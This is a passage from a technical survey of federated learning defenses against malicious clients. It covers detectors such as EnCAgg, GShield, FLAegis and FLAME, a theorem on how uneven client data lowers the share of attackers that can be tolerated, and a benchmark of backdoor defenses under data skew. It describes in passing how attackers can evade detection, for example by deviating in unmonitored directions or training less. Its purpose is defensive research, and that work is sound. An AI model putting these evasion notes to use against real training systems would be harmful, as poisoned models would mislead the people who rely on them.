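Zhang and colleagues describe honest gradients in two ways. They justify a small r by writing that most honest gradients are "tightly clustered", with malicious ones further away. When they explain the next step, they expect honest gradients to be "more dispersed" because clients' data differs, and malicious ones to be tightly grouped because attackers coordinate.

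Both descriptions can be true if attackers are closest to each other, honest clients are somewhat further apart, and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spacing within either. The honest majority in the example fits this pattern, since the attackers are 0.2 apart, the majority's members are 1 apart, and the gap between them is 3. The honest minority doesn't fit, because its members are also 3 apart and its nearest member is 13 from the majority. The two descriptions are compatible under mild skew, but as skew increases, the second becomes more accurate and the first less so.

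Projecting the gradients onto two directions adds to the problem. With ten classes, label skew alone can make honest gradients differ in nine independent directions. If those differences are larger than those the attack causes, the two directions the server uses may mainly show differences among honest clients.

Attackers can also exploit the directions that the server ignores. Zhang and colleagues tested attackers who stayed close to an honest gradient in the two directions the server uses and deviated in the others. Accuracy was 97.51% with 10% malicious clients and 94.67% with 60%, while no other tested method exceeded 76.08% at 60%. The attack did limited damage in this test, but the test didn't vary the skew.

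### What EnCAgg's results show about skew

EnCAgg's accuracy hardly depended on the number of attackers. On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, it reached 81.57% without an attack and between 80.39% and 81.54% under three attacks in which 60% of clients were malicious. Plain averaging fell below 17% under all three attacks.

How the results change with skew is unknown, because Zhang and colleagues don't say how they divided the data among the clients and don't vary the division in any experiment.

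Two of their results suggest that the skew was mild. Without attackers, Krum scored 73.46% on CIFAR-10. In the comparable test by Li, Ngai and Voigt, Krum scored lower than that even on IID data, and it did no better than guessing under Dir(0.1). The models may differ, so this comparison is only weak evidence. On a news recommendation dataset, removing the artificial bridges lowered performance by only about 0.1 points, so either there were few scattered honest clients to recover or the bridges didn't reach them.

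Zhang and colleagues varied the radius r from 0.1 to 0.9 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy was stable from 0.1 to 0.3. It fell at higher values under stealthy attacks, especially with many attackers, because the honest cluster then included them.

Some of that stability may come from rounding. When 60% of the 20 clients are malicious, eight are honest, and the method assumes the server knows at most half of them, or four. Four clients form six pairs, so r = 0.1 selects the smallest distance, while 0.2 and 0.3 both select the second-smallest. With three known clients, all three values of r select the same distance. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many clients the server knew.

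### GShield: a profile of normal similarity

*GShield* refers to a high-density cluster but has no radius. In every round, it runs k-means with k = 2 on the cosine similarities between clients' last-layer gradients. The paper assumes that the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds are free of attackers. In those rounds, the server keeps the larger, denser cluster and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its similarities. Afterwards, it accepts a client with similarity score s only if

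|s − μ|/σ ≤ z

The cutoff z thus takes over the decision from the clusters, but the paper doesn't give its value or explain how to choose it.

All clients in the opening rounds are honest, so the two-way split can only remove honest clients, and it narrows the profile the server learns. Suppose 60% of the clients have similarity scores around 0.9 and the other 40% around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each group. If the server learns only from the larger group, a typical client in the smaller one is (0.9 − 0.5)/0.05 = 8 standard deviations from the mean, and any ordinary cutoff excludes it. If the server learned from everyone, the mean would be 0.74 and the standard deviation about 0.20, so the same client would be only 1.2 standard deviations away, but the wider profile would also let in more attackers.

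The experiments used 50 clients, half of which took part in each round, and a single, moderate level of skew, Dir(0.5). Attackers relabeled examples of one class as another. The table shows what percentage of the relabeled class the final model recognized when 25% of the clients were malicious. The first two datasets contain network traffic, and the other two contain images.

| Dataset | GShield, 5 clean rounds | GShield, 10 clean rounds | GShield, 15 clean rounds | FLAME, 5 clean rounds |
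|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020 | 76.8 | 75.2 | 62.3 | 0.2 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 83.7 | 90.0 | 91.2 | 54.9 |
| FashionMNIST | 92.3 | 90.2 | 94.0 | 85.0 |
| EMNIST | 97.9 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 87.3 |

GShield protected the attacked class better than FLAME on all four datasets. More clean rounds improved the result on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 but lowered it by 14.5 points on CIC-Darknet2020 and 9.5 on EMNIST. One possible reason for this inconsistency is that similarities change during training while the profile stays fixed. The paper leaves updating the profile to future work. It reports no TPR or TNR, so the results don't show how many honest clients the cutoff removed.

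### FLAegis: counting clusters with a graph

*FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) infers from the data whether there is more than one cluster. The server divides the range of parameter values into 45 equal bands and replaces each value with its band, which should make small, consistent differences between clients stand out. It then calculates the cosine similarity between every pair of clients and applies spectral clustering.

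Spectral clustering treats clients as points in a network, linked by their similarities. It computes L = D − W, where W is the matrix of similarities and D is a diagonal matrix of each client's total similarity to the others. If the network splits into separate pieces, L has one zero eigenvalue for each piece. Updates from different groups usually have some similarity, so the server has to decide how close to zero an eigenvalue must be to count as a group.

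Suppose 30 honest clients have one kind of data and 20 have another. The similarity is 1 within each group and w between them. The eigenvalues of L are then

0, 50w, 20 + 30w (19 times) and 30 + 20w (29 times)

A common rule places the boundary at the largest jump between consecutive eigenvalues. It gives two clusters if 20 − 20w is greater than 50w, that is, when w is below about 0.29, and one cluster otherwise. A different rule would put the boundary elsewhere, and Mármol Campos and colleagues don't say which rule they use. They tested only one number of bands, 45.

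If the server finds more than one cluster, it runs k-means with k = 2 regardless of how many it found, then flags the smaller of the two resulting clusters as malicious. FLDetector does much the same after computing its gap statistic. In the example, the server would flag all 20 clients in the honest minority whenever w was low enough.

The experiments used 50 FEMNIST clients who held 47 of the 62 classes on average, which is fairly mild skew, and didn't vary the skew. Without any attackers, the detector classified only 76 to 82 percent of clients correctly and flagged the other 18 to 24 percent, all of them honest. It flags the smaller of two clusters, which can't hold more than half the clients, so if these figures are averages over rounds, the server must have found a false split in at least a third of rounds.

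The same detector reached 100% accuracy against three of the six attacks once 10% or more of the clients were malicious. There were then two real groups for its forced split to separate. Against two subtler attacks, Min-Max and Min-Sum, accuracy was about 73% with 10% malicious clients, below the 90% that a detector would score by flagging nobody. With 20% or more malicious clients, accuracy against both rose above 95%.

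The false alarms barely show in the final model's accuracy, which was about 83% to 84% without attackers, compared with 84.5% for plain averaging. As a backup, FLAegis combines the remaining updates by taking, for each parameter, the value around which clients are most concentrated. This limits the damage from attackers who escape detection, but it also favors the largest honest group.

### Could a deployed server choose these settings?

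| Method | Main setting | How the researchers chose it | Skew tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnCAgg | Radius, through r | 0.2 on every dataset; they also tested 0.1 to 0.9 | Not stated |
| GShield | Cutoff in standard deviations | Not stated | Dir(0.5) only |
| FLAegis | Rule for counting clusters | Not stated | One set of FEMNIST writers |

EnCAgg calculates its radius from gradients that a deployed server would have, provided the server can correctly identify some honest clients. Zhang and colleagues support r = 0.2 with test accuracy under attacks they launched themselves, whereas a deployed server doesn't know which attack to prepare for or how skewed its clients' data is. Using the same r on three datasets gives some protection against overfitting, but not against a kind of skew that none of them contained.

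GShield needs several rounds without attackers. An operator could admit only trusted clients at first, but a profile built from those clients might not fit honest ones who joined later. *FL-CLEANER* (2025), whose detector scores clients by reconstruction error, similarly notes that when data is non-IID, real clients' errors can't be predicted from sample training.

A server that knows that certain clients are honest can count how many of them a given threshold excludes. It can then estimate the TNR for the groups those clients belong to, but not the TNR for other honest groups or the TPR.

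## How uneven data lowers the share of attackers that can be tolerated

Better settings can improve a detector, but if there are enough attackers and the honest clients' data differs enough, no server can guarantee a useful model, however it filters or combines the updates. In earlier theory, the limit on the share of attackers was half the clients, regardless of their data. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) calculated how this limit depends on the data and proved that uneven data can make it much lower.

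### The goal, and two measures of unevenness

Suppose f of n clients are malicious, and the server knows f but not which clients are malicious. Each honest client i has a loss Lᵢ(w), the average error of model w on its data, and L(w) is the average of these losses over all honest clients. The server tries to find one shared model that minimizes L(w). Every honest client counts equally in L(w), so a model trained without the updates of an honest minority usually doesn't minimize it.

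The server can't guarantee anything if honest clients may differ without limit. Allouah and colleagues therefore assume a condition called (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity. For every model w:

average of ‖∇Lᵢ(w) − ∇L(w)‖² over honest clients ≤ G² + B² × ‖∇L(w)‖²

Here ∇Lᵢ(w) is client i's gradient and ∇L(w) is the average honest gradient, so the left side is the variance of the honest gradients. At the best shared model the average gradient is zero, and G² limits the variance that remains. B sets how fast the variance may grow with the length of the average gradient. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) relates G to the distance between the clients' best models and B to differences in the scale of their gradients.

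The one-parameter example used for FLDetector shows the difference. The gradient is w for 70 honest clients and w − 10 for the other 30. The two groups are always 10 apart, so the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 × 10² = 21, and the condition holds with G² = 21 and B = 0. If the minority's gradient is 2(w − 10) instead, the groups are |w − 20| apart. This distance grows without limit as w moves away from 20, so no fixed G² is large enough and B must be positive. Most earlier analyses assumed B = 0, but Allouah and colleagues show that this assumption fails even for least-squares regression.

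### The limit and the error below it

The theorem covers average losses that are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upward everywhere at least as much as a parabola with curvature μ. Such a loss has a single lowest point. For any G above zero, an algorithm can guarantee a bounded error on all data that meets the condition only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

Below this limit, some error is still unavoidable in the worst case. The excess loss, which is the amount by which L(w) exceeds its lowest possible value, is at least

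(1/8μ) × f × G² / (n − (2 + B²) × f)

The last column of this table applies the formula to 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, with G = μ = 1:

| B² | Malicious share at which guarantees end | Unavoidable excess loss with 10% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.0156 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.0179 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.0208 |
| 7 | 1/9 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 1/10 | No finite bound |

The error rises slowly at first and then steeply as the share of attackers approaches the 10% limit. Doubling G quadruples the error but doesn't change the limit, which depends only on B. A constant gap between honest groups therefore makes the model less accurate, while a gap that grows with the gradient also lowers the share of attackers the server can tolerate. This limit applies to every algorithm, whereas the p/(1 + p) condition applies only to detectors that keep the largest cluster.

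The theorem requires G to be above zero. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) explains that when G is zero, honest clients can become so alike that any attacker who deviates stands out.

### Two stories that fit the same updates

The proof constructs a case in which the server can't tell which of two groups is honest. A version with one parameter and 100 clients, 25 of them malicious, shows how it works:

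- 25 clients have the steep loss ½(w − z)², which is lowest at z.
- 50 clients have the flatter loss ½cw², which is lowest at 0. Their curvature, c, is at most 1.
- 25 clients have the steep loss ½w², which is also lowest at 0.

In one scenario, the steep clients at z are honest and the steep clients at 0 are malicious. In the other, the roles are reversed. The 50 flatter clients are honest in both. The malicious clients invent a loss and compute their gradients from it correctly, so the server receives the same gradients in both scenarios, in every round.

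But the best model depends on whether the steep clients at z are honest. If they are, it is z/(1 + 2c), which is close to z when c is small because the flatter clients' loss barely changes with w. If they are malicious, it is 0. The server has to choose the same model in both cases, and the safest choice is halfway between 0 and z/(1 + 2c).

For each value of c, this table gives the largest z that satisfies the condition with G² = 1 and B² = 2, and the excess loss at the halfway point:

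| Curvature of the flatter clients, c | Distance between the steep groups, z | Excess loss at the halfway point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 17.4 | 12.3 |
| 0.001 | 54.8 | 125 |

As the 50 clients' losses get flatter, the steep groups can be further apart, and the error has no upper bound because 25% is exactly the limit for B² = 2. With groups of 20, 60 and 20 clients, 20% are malicious. The same construction then violates the condition once c falls below about 0.053, so the distance between the steep groups and the error both stay finite.

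Half of the clients are honest in both scenarios, but their data carries little information about where the best model is. Its location therefore depends on the two steep groups, which are equally large.

The theorem describes a worst case. The clients in the first row of the table also satisfy the condition with B² = 2, yet the unavoidable error is only 0.06 when 25% of clients are malicious. When the share of malicious clients exceeds the limit, training can still succeed on particular data, but no algorithm can guarantee success on all data with the same G and B.

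### Why the limit applies to detectors

A detector that excludes some clients and averages the rest is one more algorithm that has to give the same answer in both stories. For c = 0.01, the server's options have these excess losses:

| What the server does | If the steep clients at 17.4 are honest | If they are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes the steep clients at 17.4 | 49.3 | 0 |
| Excludes the steep clients at 0 | 0 | 49.3 |
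| Averages everyone | 12.1 | 12.6 |

As with the twenty clients on a line, even if the server found all three groups, it could not determine which steep group to exclude. If it chooses wrongly, it keeps all 25 attackers and discards 25 of the 75 honest clients, which gives a TPR of 0% and a TNR of 67%. The excess loss is then four times as large as at the halfway point. Choosing at random gives an expected excess loss of 24.6 in either scenario, about twice that of averaging everyone.

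Observing clients for more rounds doesn't help either. Each attacker follows one fixed loss throughout training, so a test that looks for unpredictable clients, such as FLDetector's, can't detect it. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) states more generally that a server can't distinguish Byzantine clients from honest clients whose losses are outliers.

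The argument assumes that the server has no outside information. Information that one client in a steep group was honest would let the server tell the two scenarios apart. The same information about one of the 50 flatter clients wouldn't help, since they are honest in both. The argument also assumes that the goal is a single shared model. A server that trained a separate model for each group wouldn't have to choose between the groups.

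Attackers in the proof can also invent any loss, which real attackers may not be able to do. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) studies attackers who can only change the labels of their training examples. It proves that, against such attackers, the error of plain averaging is within a constant factor of the best possible, provided the clients' data is uneven enough.

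### Ten clients with one digit each

Allouah and colleagues used MNIST to test whether training can break down when fewer than half of the workers are malicious. They gave each of ten honest workers images of a different digit and added between one and nine malicious workers that reversed the signs of their gradients. The model was a logistic regression, which computes each digit's score directly from the pixels. The server applied nearest-neighbor mixing and then one of four rules: Krum, the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median or the coordinate-wise trimmed mean.

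All four rules failed to converge once more than a quarter of the workers were malicious. The experiment can't locate the threshold precisely, because going from three malicious workers to four raises their share from 23% to 29%. The paper's appendix instead places the threshold slightly below a quarter.

If the theorem's limit caused the failure, B² would have to be between about 1.5 and 2.3. Allouah and colleagues estimated B, but their method couldn't confirm this. They write that G and B are difficult to compute because the condition must hold for every possible model. As an approximation, they checked 101 models on a straight line between the trained model and a very distant one. They then chose the values of G and B that gave the smallest error bound, but considered B² only up to (n − 2f)/f. At that value the theorem's limit equals the actual malicious share, so their estimate of B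 could not have predicted a failure.

The experiment therefore shows that four good rules fail on very uneven data even when well under half of the clients are malicious. It doesn't show that every rule would, and it used only one attack. In a wider set of tests with logistic regression on MNIST, Gaucher and colleagues also found that training failed with a smaller share of malicious clients when the data was more uneven.

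### What makes B large

In the two-story example, B is positive because some clients' losses are steeper than others. Two formulas give an upper bound on B² using the curvature of the losses. Allouah and colleagues use 2 × (largest client curvature)/μ − 1. Gaucher and colleagues use 2Δ²/μ², where Δ is the largest difference in curvature between any two honest clients. The second bound is zero when all clients have the same curvature, as it should be.

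The bounds can be loose. In the FLDetector example with curvatures of 1 and 2, which average 1.3, both formulas give G² = 99.4, and a direct calculation finds the smallest B² that works with that G²:

| Method | B² | Resulting limit on the malicious share |
|---|---|---|
| Largest curvature | 2.08 | 25% |
| Difference in curvature | 1.18 | 31% |
| Direct calculation | 0.25 | 44% |

Even the direct value depends on the choice of G². Allowing a larger G² lowers B² to almost 0.12 and raises the limit on the share of attackers to 47%. A server can't do this calculation, because it would need the honest clients' losses.

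In *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) derived the unevenness from the data instead of assuming values for it. They found that in linear regression, differences between the clients' true models contribute only to G. The part that acts like B² comes from sampling error and shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the number of new examples each client uses per round. With enough examples and a good enough aggregation rule, the server can get a guarantee for any malicious share below one half.

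For this result, Toso and colleagues assume that every client's inputs have the same covariance, meaning that they vary and correlate in the same way. This matters because, in linear regression, the curvature of a client's loss depends only on its inputs. The assumption rules out many kinds of feature skew. It would also rule out the MNIST experiment, because images of different digits vary in different ways. Still, the result suggests that differences in the right answers for similar inputs lower the limit less than differences in the inputs themselves.

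### How far existing rules fall short

The theorem describes what no algorithm can do, and existing rules guarantee much less. Their guarantees use the number κ introduced with nearest-neighbor mixing, which measures how much of the honest clients' variance ends up as error in the combined update. Allouah and colleagues proved that training converges if κB² is below 1, with a remaining squared gradient of at most

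κG² / (1 − κB²)

In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues had shown that κ can't be smaller than f/(n − 2f). Substituting this lower bound into κB² < 1 gives f/n < 1/(2 + B²), which is the theorem's limit. But according to the 2023 paper, no known rule achieves this lower bound.

For B² = 2, the theorem rules out any guarantee when 25% or more of clients are malicious. The published bound for nearest-neighbor mixing combined with a median gives a guarantee only up to about 3%. Gaucher and colleagues prove a near-optimal error for a rule related to centered clipping, but only when fewer than 1/14 of clients (about 7%) are malicious. It remains unclear what a server could guarantee between 7% and 25%. The rules often do better in practice than their guarantees suggest, as in the MNIST experiment.

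A poor rule can also increase the error. Ruan and colleagues proved that for any κ, there are losses and a rule with that κ for which an error of order κG²/(1 − κB²) is unavoidable. With κ = 0.2 and G = 1, this expression is 0.2 for B² = 0, 0.33 for B² = 2 and 1 for B² = 4, and it grows without bound as B² approaches 5. Training may also slow down. The bound for strongly convex losses multiplies the rate of progress by 1 − κB², so κB² = 0.8 means about five times as many rounds as κB² = 0. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether this slowdown is unavoidable.

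Ruan and colleagues also separated the effect of uneven data from that of noisy gradients, using 17 honest workers and no attackers. They trained with and without momentum, where each worker sends a running average of its recent gradients. When the data was nearly even but each gradient came from a single image, momentum brought the robust rules close to plain averaging. When the data was very uneven, at Dir(0.1), and each gradient came from 64 images, the robust rules performed worse than plain averaging with or without momentum. Like larger batches, momentum reduces noise but not the differences between clients' data.

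Privacy protection adds another source of error. Xiang and colleagues studied servers that must hide whether any particular client's data was used. Their lower bound on error has an extra term that grows with the number of parameters and falls with the square of the number of honest clients. Small groups of clients are therefore affected most, since halving the number of honest clients makes the main part of that term four times as large.

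### A good starting model can raise the limit

The two-story proof needs the steep groups to be arbitrarily far apart, which is impossible if honest clients' gradients have a known maximum length at the starting model. In the example, the length of a steep client's gradient is the distance from the current model to that client's best model. If no honest gradient is longer than 10 at the start, the starting model must be within 10 of both 0 and z for both stories to be possible. The steep groups are then at most 20 apart, which also limits the error.

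*The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact in a method called adaptive robust clipping. The server sorts the gradients by length and shortens the longest ones to the length of the longest remaining gradient. With f malicious workers among n, it shortens 2(f/n)(n − f) gradients, rounded down, which is three when two of 12 workers are malicious. It then applies nearest-neighbor mixing and one of the usual aggregation rules. The combined update can never be longer than the longest honest gradient, so attackers can't push the model away quickly.

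If honest gradients are bounded at the start, this method raises the limit on the malicious share from 1/(2 + B²) to 1/2, but the guarantee is weak. The main theorem ensures an error below the earlier lower bound only when the malicious share is just under the old limit. For B² = 2, that means between about 24.98% and 25%, where the lower bound is already very large. The theorem's upper bound on the error also grows exponentially with the excess loss of the starting model.

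The experiments, which again used MNIST with ten honest workers and an extreme split of the data, are more encouraging. As in the tests of mixing, each accuracy is the highest reached in training under the most damaging of five attacks. Without clipping, the trimmed mean and the geometric median reached only about 15% accuracy with a single attacker among 11 workers. With adaptive clipping, both exceeded 85% with one or two attackers, and the trimmed mean reached about 70% with three.

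In the earlier MNIST experiment, some rules survived sign-flipping until about a quarter of the workers were malicious, but those rules can fail at 9% under a stronger attack. Learning was still possible at 9% despite the uneven data, since clipping produced a useful model from similarly uneven data with 17% malicious workers.

The advantage depended on the starting model. When Allouah and colleagues multiplied the initial parameters by five, accuracy with one attacker fell to about 10% with or without clipping. Training without attackers did similarly badly from that starting point.

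## Nine defenses tested under label, feature and quantity skew

The theorem describes worst-case data, and ordinary data may be easier to handle. Ye and colleagues tested nine detectors on image and loan data that they split among clients in several ways. The best detectors worked under added noise and moderate label skew, but failed to stop the backdoor under the stronger label skew of Dir(0.1).

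### How the benchmark works

In the default setup, 30 of the 100 clients are malicious, and the server picks 25 clients at random in each round. The distributed backdoor attack (DBA) splits the trigger into pieces, and each malicious client plants only one piece in a fifth of its examples. The datasets are EMNIST and FEMNIST (handwritten characters), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10 (small photographs), and LOAN (loan applications).

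A defense succeeds if backdoor accuracy falls below 20% and main-task accuracy is at most three points lower than with plain averaging. Defenses generally succeeded when their true positive rate (TPR) was above 95%. An average round has 7.5 attackers, so a detector with a 95% TPR misses about three attackers every eight rounds.

Defenses that discard honest clients can still meet the criterion. FLAME's cluster needs just over half of the 25 clients, and 17 or 18 of the 25 are honest on average, so FLAME can discard about four honest clients in every round and still pass. On CIFAR-100, a model that never recognizes three of the 100 classes can also pass, because it loses at most three points of accuracy.

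This table summarizes the results that Ye and colleagues describe, mainly for CIFAR-10:

| Defense | What it compares | Label skew | Added noise | Quantity skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Distances between clients | Failed at Dir(0.1) | Held | Held, with less separation |
| FreqFed | Updates converted into frequencies | Failed at Dir(0.1) | Held | Groups overlapped |
| FLDetector | How predictable each client is | Failed at Dir(0.1) | Held | Held |
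| FLShield | Each model's errors, class by class | Failed at Dir(0.1) and #C = 2 | Held | Held |
| FoolsGold | Similarity of last-layer updates | Failed | Held | Held |
| CrowdGuard | Activations inside each model | Failed | Held | Failed |
| FL-Defender | Last-layer updates against a median | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| FLTrust | Updates against the server's own | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Multi-metrics | Each client's summed distances | Mostly failed | Mostly failed | Mostly failed |

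### Label skew

Label skew weakened the defenses most. At Dir(0.1), backdoor accuracy was 91.87% with FLAME, 93.45% with FreqFed and 96.3% with FLDetector. The last figure is less informative because FLDetector needs several rounds of history before it can flag anyone. The backdoor takes hold during those rounds and fades slowly afterwards, so Ye and colleagues judged FLDetector by its TPR instead.

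FLAME and FreqFed describe each client by a list of its distances to all the others. When honest clients hold similar data, their lists are similar. The lists diverge as the clients' class mixes diverge, until some honest clients are as hard to assign to a cluster as the attackers.

FLShield measures how a client's training changes the model's error on clean examples of each class. A backdoored model tends to have higher errors than an honest client's model. But an honest client with only two classes also trains a model that does badly on the other eight, and FLShield failed at #C = 2 although it worked at #C = 3.

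CrowdGuard has other clients run each model on their own data. An honest model trained mostly on cats tends to predict "cat", much as a backdoored model tends to predict the attacker's chosen class. The two kinds of model look alike to a checking client that has few cat examples.

FL-Defender and FoolsGold examine only the last layer, which label skew itself strongly affects. FoolsGold looks for clients whose updates are suspiciously similar. Under label skew, the attackers' data also differs from one attacker to another, so their updates no longer match, and backdoor accuracy stayed above 92%.

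Nguyen and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern. FoolsGold reduced backdoor accuracy to 0% on the naturally uneven Reddit data but left it at 100% on CIFAR-10 images divided at random. The two studies are compatible if the Reddit attackers trained on similar data, because FoolsGold works best when attackers resemble one another and honest clients don't.

FLTrust compares clients against the server's own clean data, which is a poor reference when clients' data is uneven, and it detected only about half of the attackers. Multi-metrics adds up each client's distances to all the others. This loses information because a client at distances 1 and 9 from two others has the same total as one at distances 5 and 5. Someone must also choose in advance how many clients the method selects.

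Label skew also weakens defenses that don't cluster clients. In *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a model on MNIST with 20 clients, a quarter of which were malicious and relabeled 5s as 8s. Existing robust rules withstood this attack on IID data but not under label skew. The researchers chose these digits because, even without attackers, the model classified only about 60% of 5s correctly and often misclassified them as 8s. The attack therefore made an existing error more common, and a server couldn't tell from the errors whether anyone was attacking.

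### Where FLAME stops working

Ye and colleagues also gradually increased the skew for the three best defenses, lowering the number of classes per client (#C) from 10 to 1 and the Dirichlet parameter α from 1.0 to 0.1. On CIFAR-10, FLAME stopped working when α fell below 0.4 and when each client held a single class.

This boundary doesn't correspond to any one amount of label skew. The table below gives skew as the sum of the absolute differences between a client's class shares and the population's, the measure Zhao and colleagues used. The values for Dirichlet splits are approximate averages over clients.

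| Split | Label skew | Amount of data per client | FLAME on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(0.5) | 0.9 | Varies | Works |
| Dir(0.3) | 1.1 | Varies | Fails |
| #C = 3 | 1.4 | About equal | Works |
| Dir(0.1) | 1.4 | Varies widely | Fails |
| #C = 2 | 1.6 | About equal | Works |
| #C = 1 | 1.8 | About equal | Fails |

FLAME worked with two classes per client but failed at Dir(0.3), where the average client's labels are much less skewed. One likely reason is that clients with two classes each are all equally skewed and hold about the same amount of data, whereas a Dirichlet split gives some clients a fairly balanced mix of classes and others almost a single class. At Dir(0.3), the tenth of clients with the most data also hold at least 4.8 times as much as the tenth with the least. The honest clients then form a group that is dense in some places and sparse in others, which is hard for any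 density-based method to handle.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that none of these splits creates a few large, distinct groups of honest clients. When each client holds two of the ten classes, there are 45 possible pairs, so on average only about two clients in 100 share a given pair. Losing a few scattered honest clients each round does little harm, as with the clustering rule that Li, Ngai and Voigt tested. If the clients were two kinds of specialist hospital, FLAME might fail at milder skew.

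Ye and colleagues recommend FLAME, FreqFed and FLShield for data that is only mildly uneven. A server's operator can't easily follow this advice without knowing how uneven the clients' data is.

### Noise and handwriting

Feature skew did little harm to the defenses in the benchmark. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation up to 0.1 added to the images, they performed almost exactly as they did on IID data. Most also succeeded on FEMNIST, where clients hold characters handwritten by different people.

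Neither test is difficult. Noise at this level barely changes what the model learns from a photograph. Each FEMNIST client holds data from several writers, which reduces the differences between clients. Ye and colleagues attribute the good results on FEMNIST to the simplicity of the task, and they acknowledge that these two cases are far from enough to represent feature skew in practice.

FL-Defender is the exception among the otherwise promising results. With added noise or quantity skew, it lowered backdoor accuracy by only 14 to 23 points, even though honest and malicious clients were clearly separated. The problem was its reference point. FL-Defender describes each client by a list of numbers, takes the median of each number separately, and uses the result to represent an honest client. But an honest majority guarantees only that each median lies within the range of the honest values,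 and the median value can still come from an attacker.

Suppose that seven of ten clients are honest:

| Clients | First number | Second number | Distance from the median point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 honest | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 honest | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 malicious | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The median of the first number is 0, which only attackers have, and the median of the second is 1, which only honest clients have. No client matches the resulting point, (0, 1). The attackers are closer to it than any honest client is, so a detector that treats clients near this point as honest would rank all three attackers above all seven honest clients.

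### Quantity skew

Quantity skew can hide attackers who have little data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, or 500 per client on average. Under qDir(0.5), which divides the images by a single Dirichlet draw with α = 0.5, about a quarter of the clients would hold fewer than 50. In this benchmark, a client with 500 images takes about 24 training steps per round, while one with fewer than 50 takes three. A malicious client with so few examples learns little of the backdoor in one round, and its update stays close to the honest ones.

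Ye and colleagues observed this effect with FLAME and FreqFed. They report that quantity skew weakens both defenses across their four main image datasets, although FLAME still had a high TPR on CIFAR-10. CrowdGuard had a different problem. Honest clients with very little data overfit their few samples, so their models behaved unlike other honest models, and CrowdGuard couldn't distinguish them from malicious ones.

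The server in the benchmark gives every update equal weight. If it weighted clients by their number of examples, malicious clients with little data would have less influence, but attackers could then lie about how much data they have.

### Loan applications from 51 clients

LOAN combines several kinds of skew. Each of its 51 clients holds the loan applications from one US state, so the clients differ in how much data they have and in what their applicants are like. Only FL-Defender and FoolsGold succeeded on it, although both failed under label skew on photographs.

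This is probably because application outcomes are distributed similarly in every state. With little label skew, the clients' last layers differ mainly because of the backdoor. Defenses that examine the whole update are also affected by every other difference between the states.

Ye and colleagues conclude that mixed skew is harder to defend against. They may be right, but LOAN also differs from the other datasets because it is a table of numbers and uses a different kind of model. They didn't compare it with an evenly divided version of the same data, so it is unclear how much the skew contributed.

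### Harder tasks and gentler attacks

The defenses did slightly worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 and failed in almost every case on CINIC-10. CINIC-10 has the same number of classes as CIFAR-10 but 4.5 times as many images, and its images are more varied. The defenses also failed more often when Ye and colleagues replaced the 18-layer network with one of 34 or 50 layers. On harder tasks, honest clients' updates are less consistent in direction, which has much the same effect as uneven data. FLShield failed on CINIC-10 even with IID data, so skew doesn't fully explain the failures there.

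Many published defenses have never been tested on tasks this hard. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers. About 30% tested their defense only on MNIST, where even a weak defense can look robust, and about 40% used simplistic attacks.

A backdoor attack can be easier to stop when attackers tamper with more of their examples. When Ye and colleagues raised the tampered share from 10% to 50%, backdoor accuracy generally fell. At #C = 2, FoolsGold failed when attackers tampered with 20% of their examples but succeeded at 40% and 50%. Heavier tampering puts more of the backdoor into each update, which makes the update easier to recognize.

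The number of training passes had a similar effect. At #C = 2, FLAME succeeded when malicious clients made three, six or nine passes over their data but failed with only one. The level of skew at which FLAME fails therefore depends partly on the attacker, who can change it by training less. Multi-metrics, FLTrust, FL-Defender and CrowdGuard left backdoor accuracy high whatever the attackers did.

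### How much credit HDBSCAN deserves

Ye and colleagues conclude that HDBSCAN outperforms the other clustering algorithms in their comparison because it determines the number of clusters from the data. FLAME and FreqFed, two of the three defenses they recommend, use HDBSCAN.

This explanation doesn't quite fit FLAME, whose half-size rule allows only one cluster. FLAME benefits instead from HDBSCAN's ability to leave clients out, whereas k-means must assign every client to a cluster. With the twenty clients on a line, leaving clients out stopped the attackers but did not help the honest minority.

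The evidence is also indirect because Ye and colleagues compared complete defenses, each with its own way of measuring clients, rather than changing only the clustering algorithm. FLDetector uses k-means with k = 2 and still passed in most settings, which suggests that how a defense measures clients can matter more than which clustering algorithm it uses.

### Why FLAME's designers saw no failure

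Nguyen and colleagues reported a backdoor accuracy of 0% for FLAME at every level of skew on CIFAR-10, which seems to contradict the 91.87% at Dir(0.1). In both studies, the filter missed malicious clients under very strong skew, but the results differ on whether FLAME's other two steps, shortening updates and adding noise, can make up for that.

Three differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement:

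- **The attack.** Nguyen and colleagues mainly used constrain-and-scale, which rescales malicious updates. Shortening long updates directly counteracts this. A DBA client in the benchmark does mostly ordinary training, so its update need not be unusually long.
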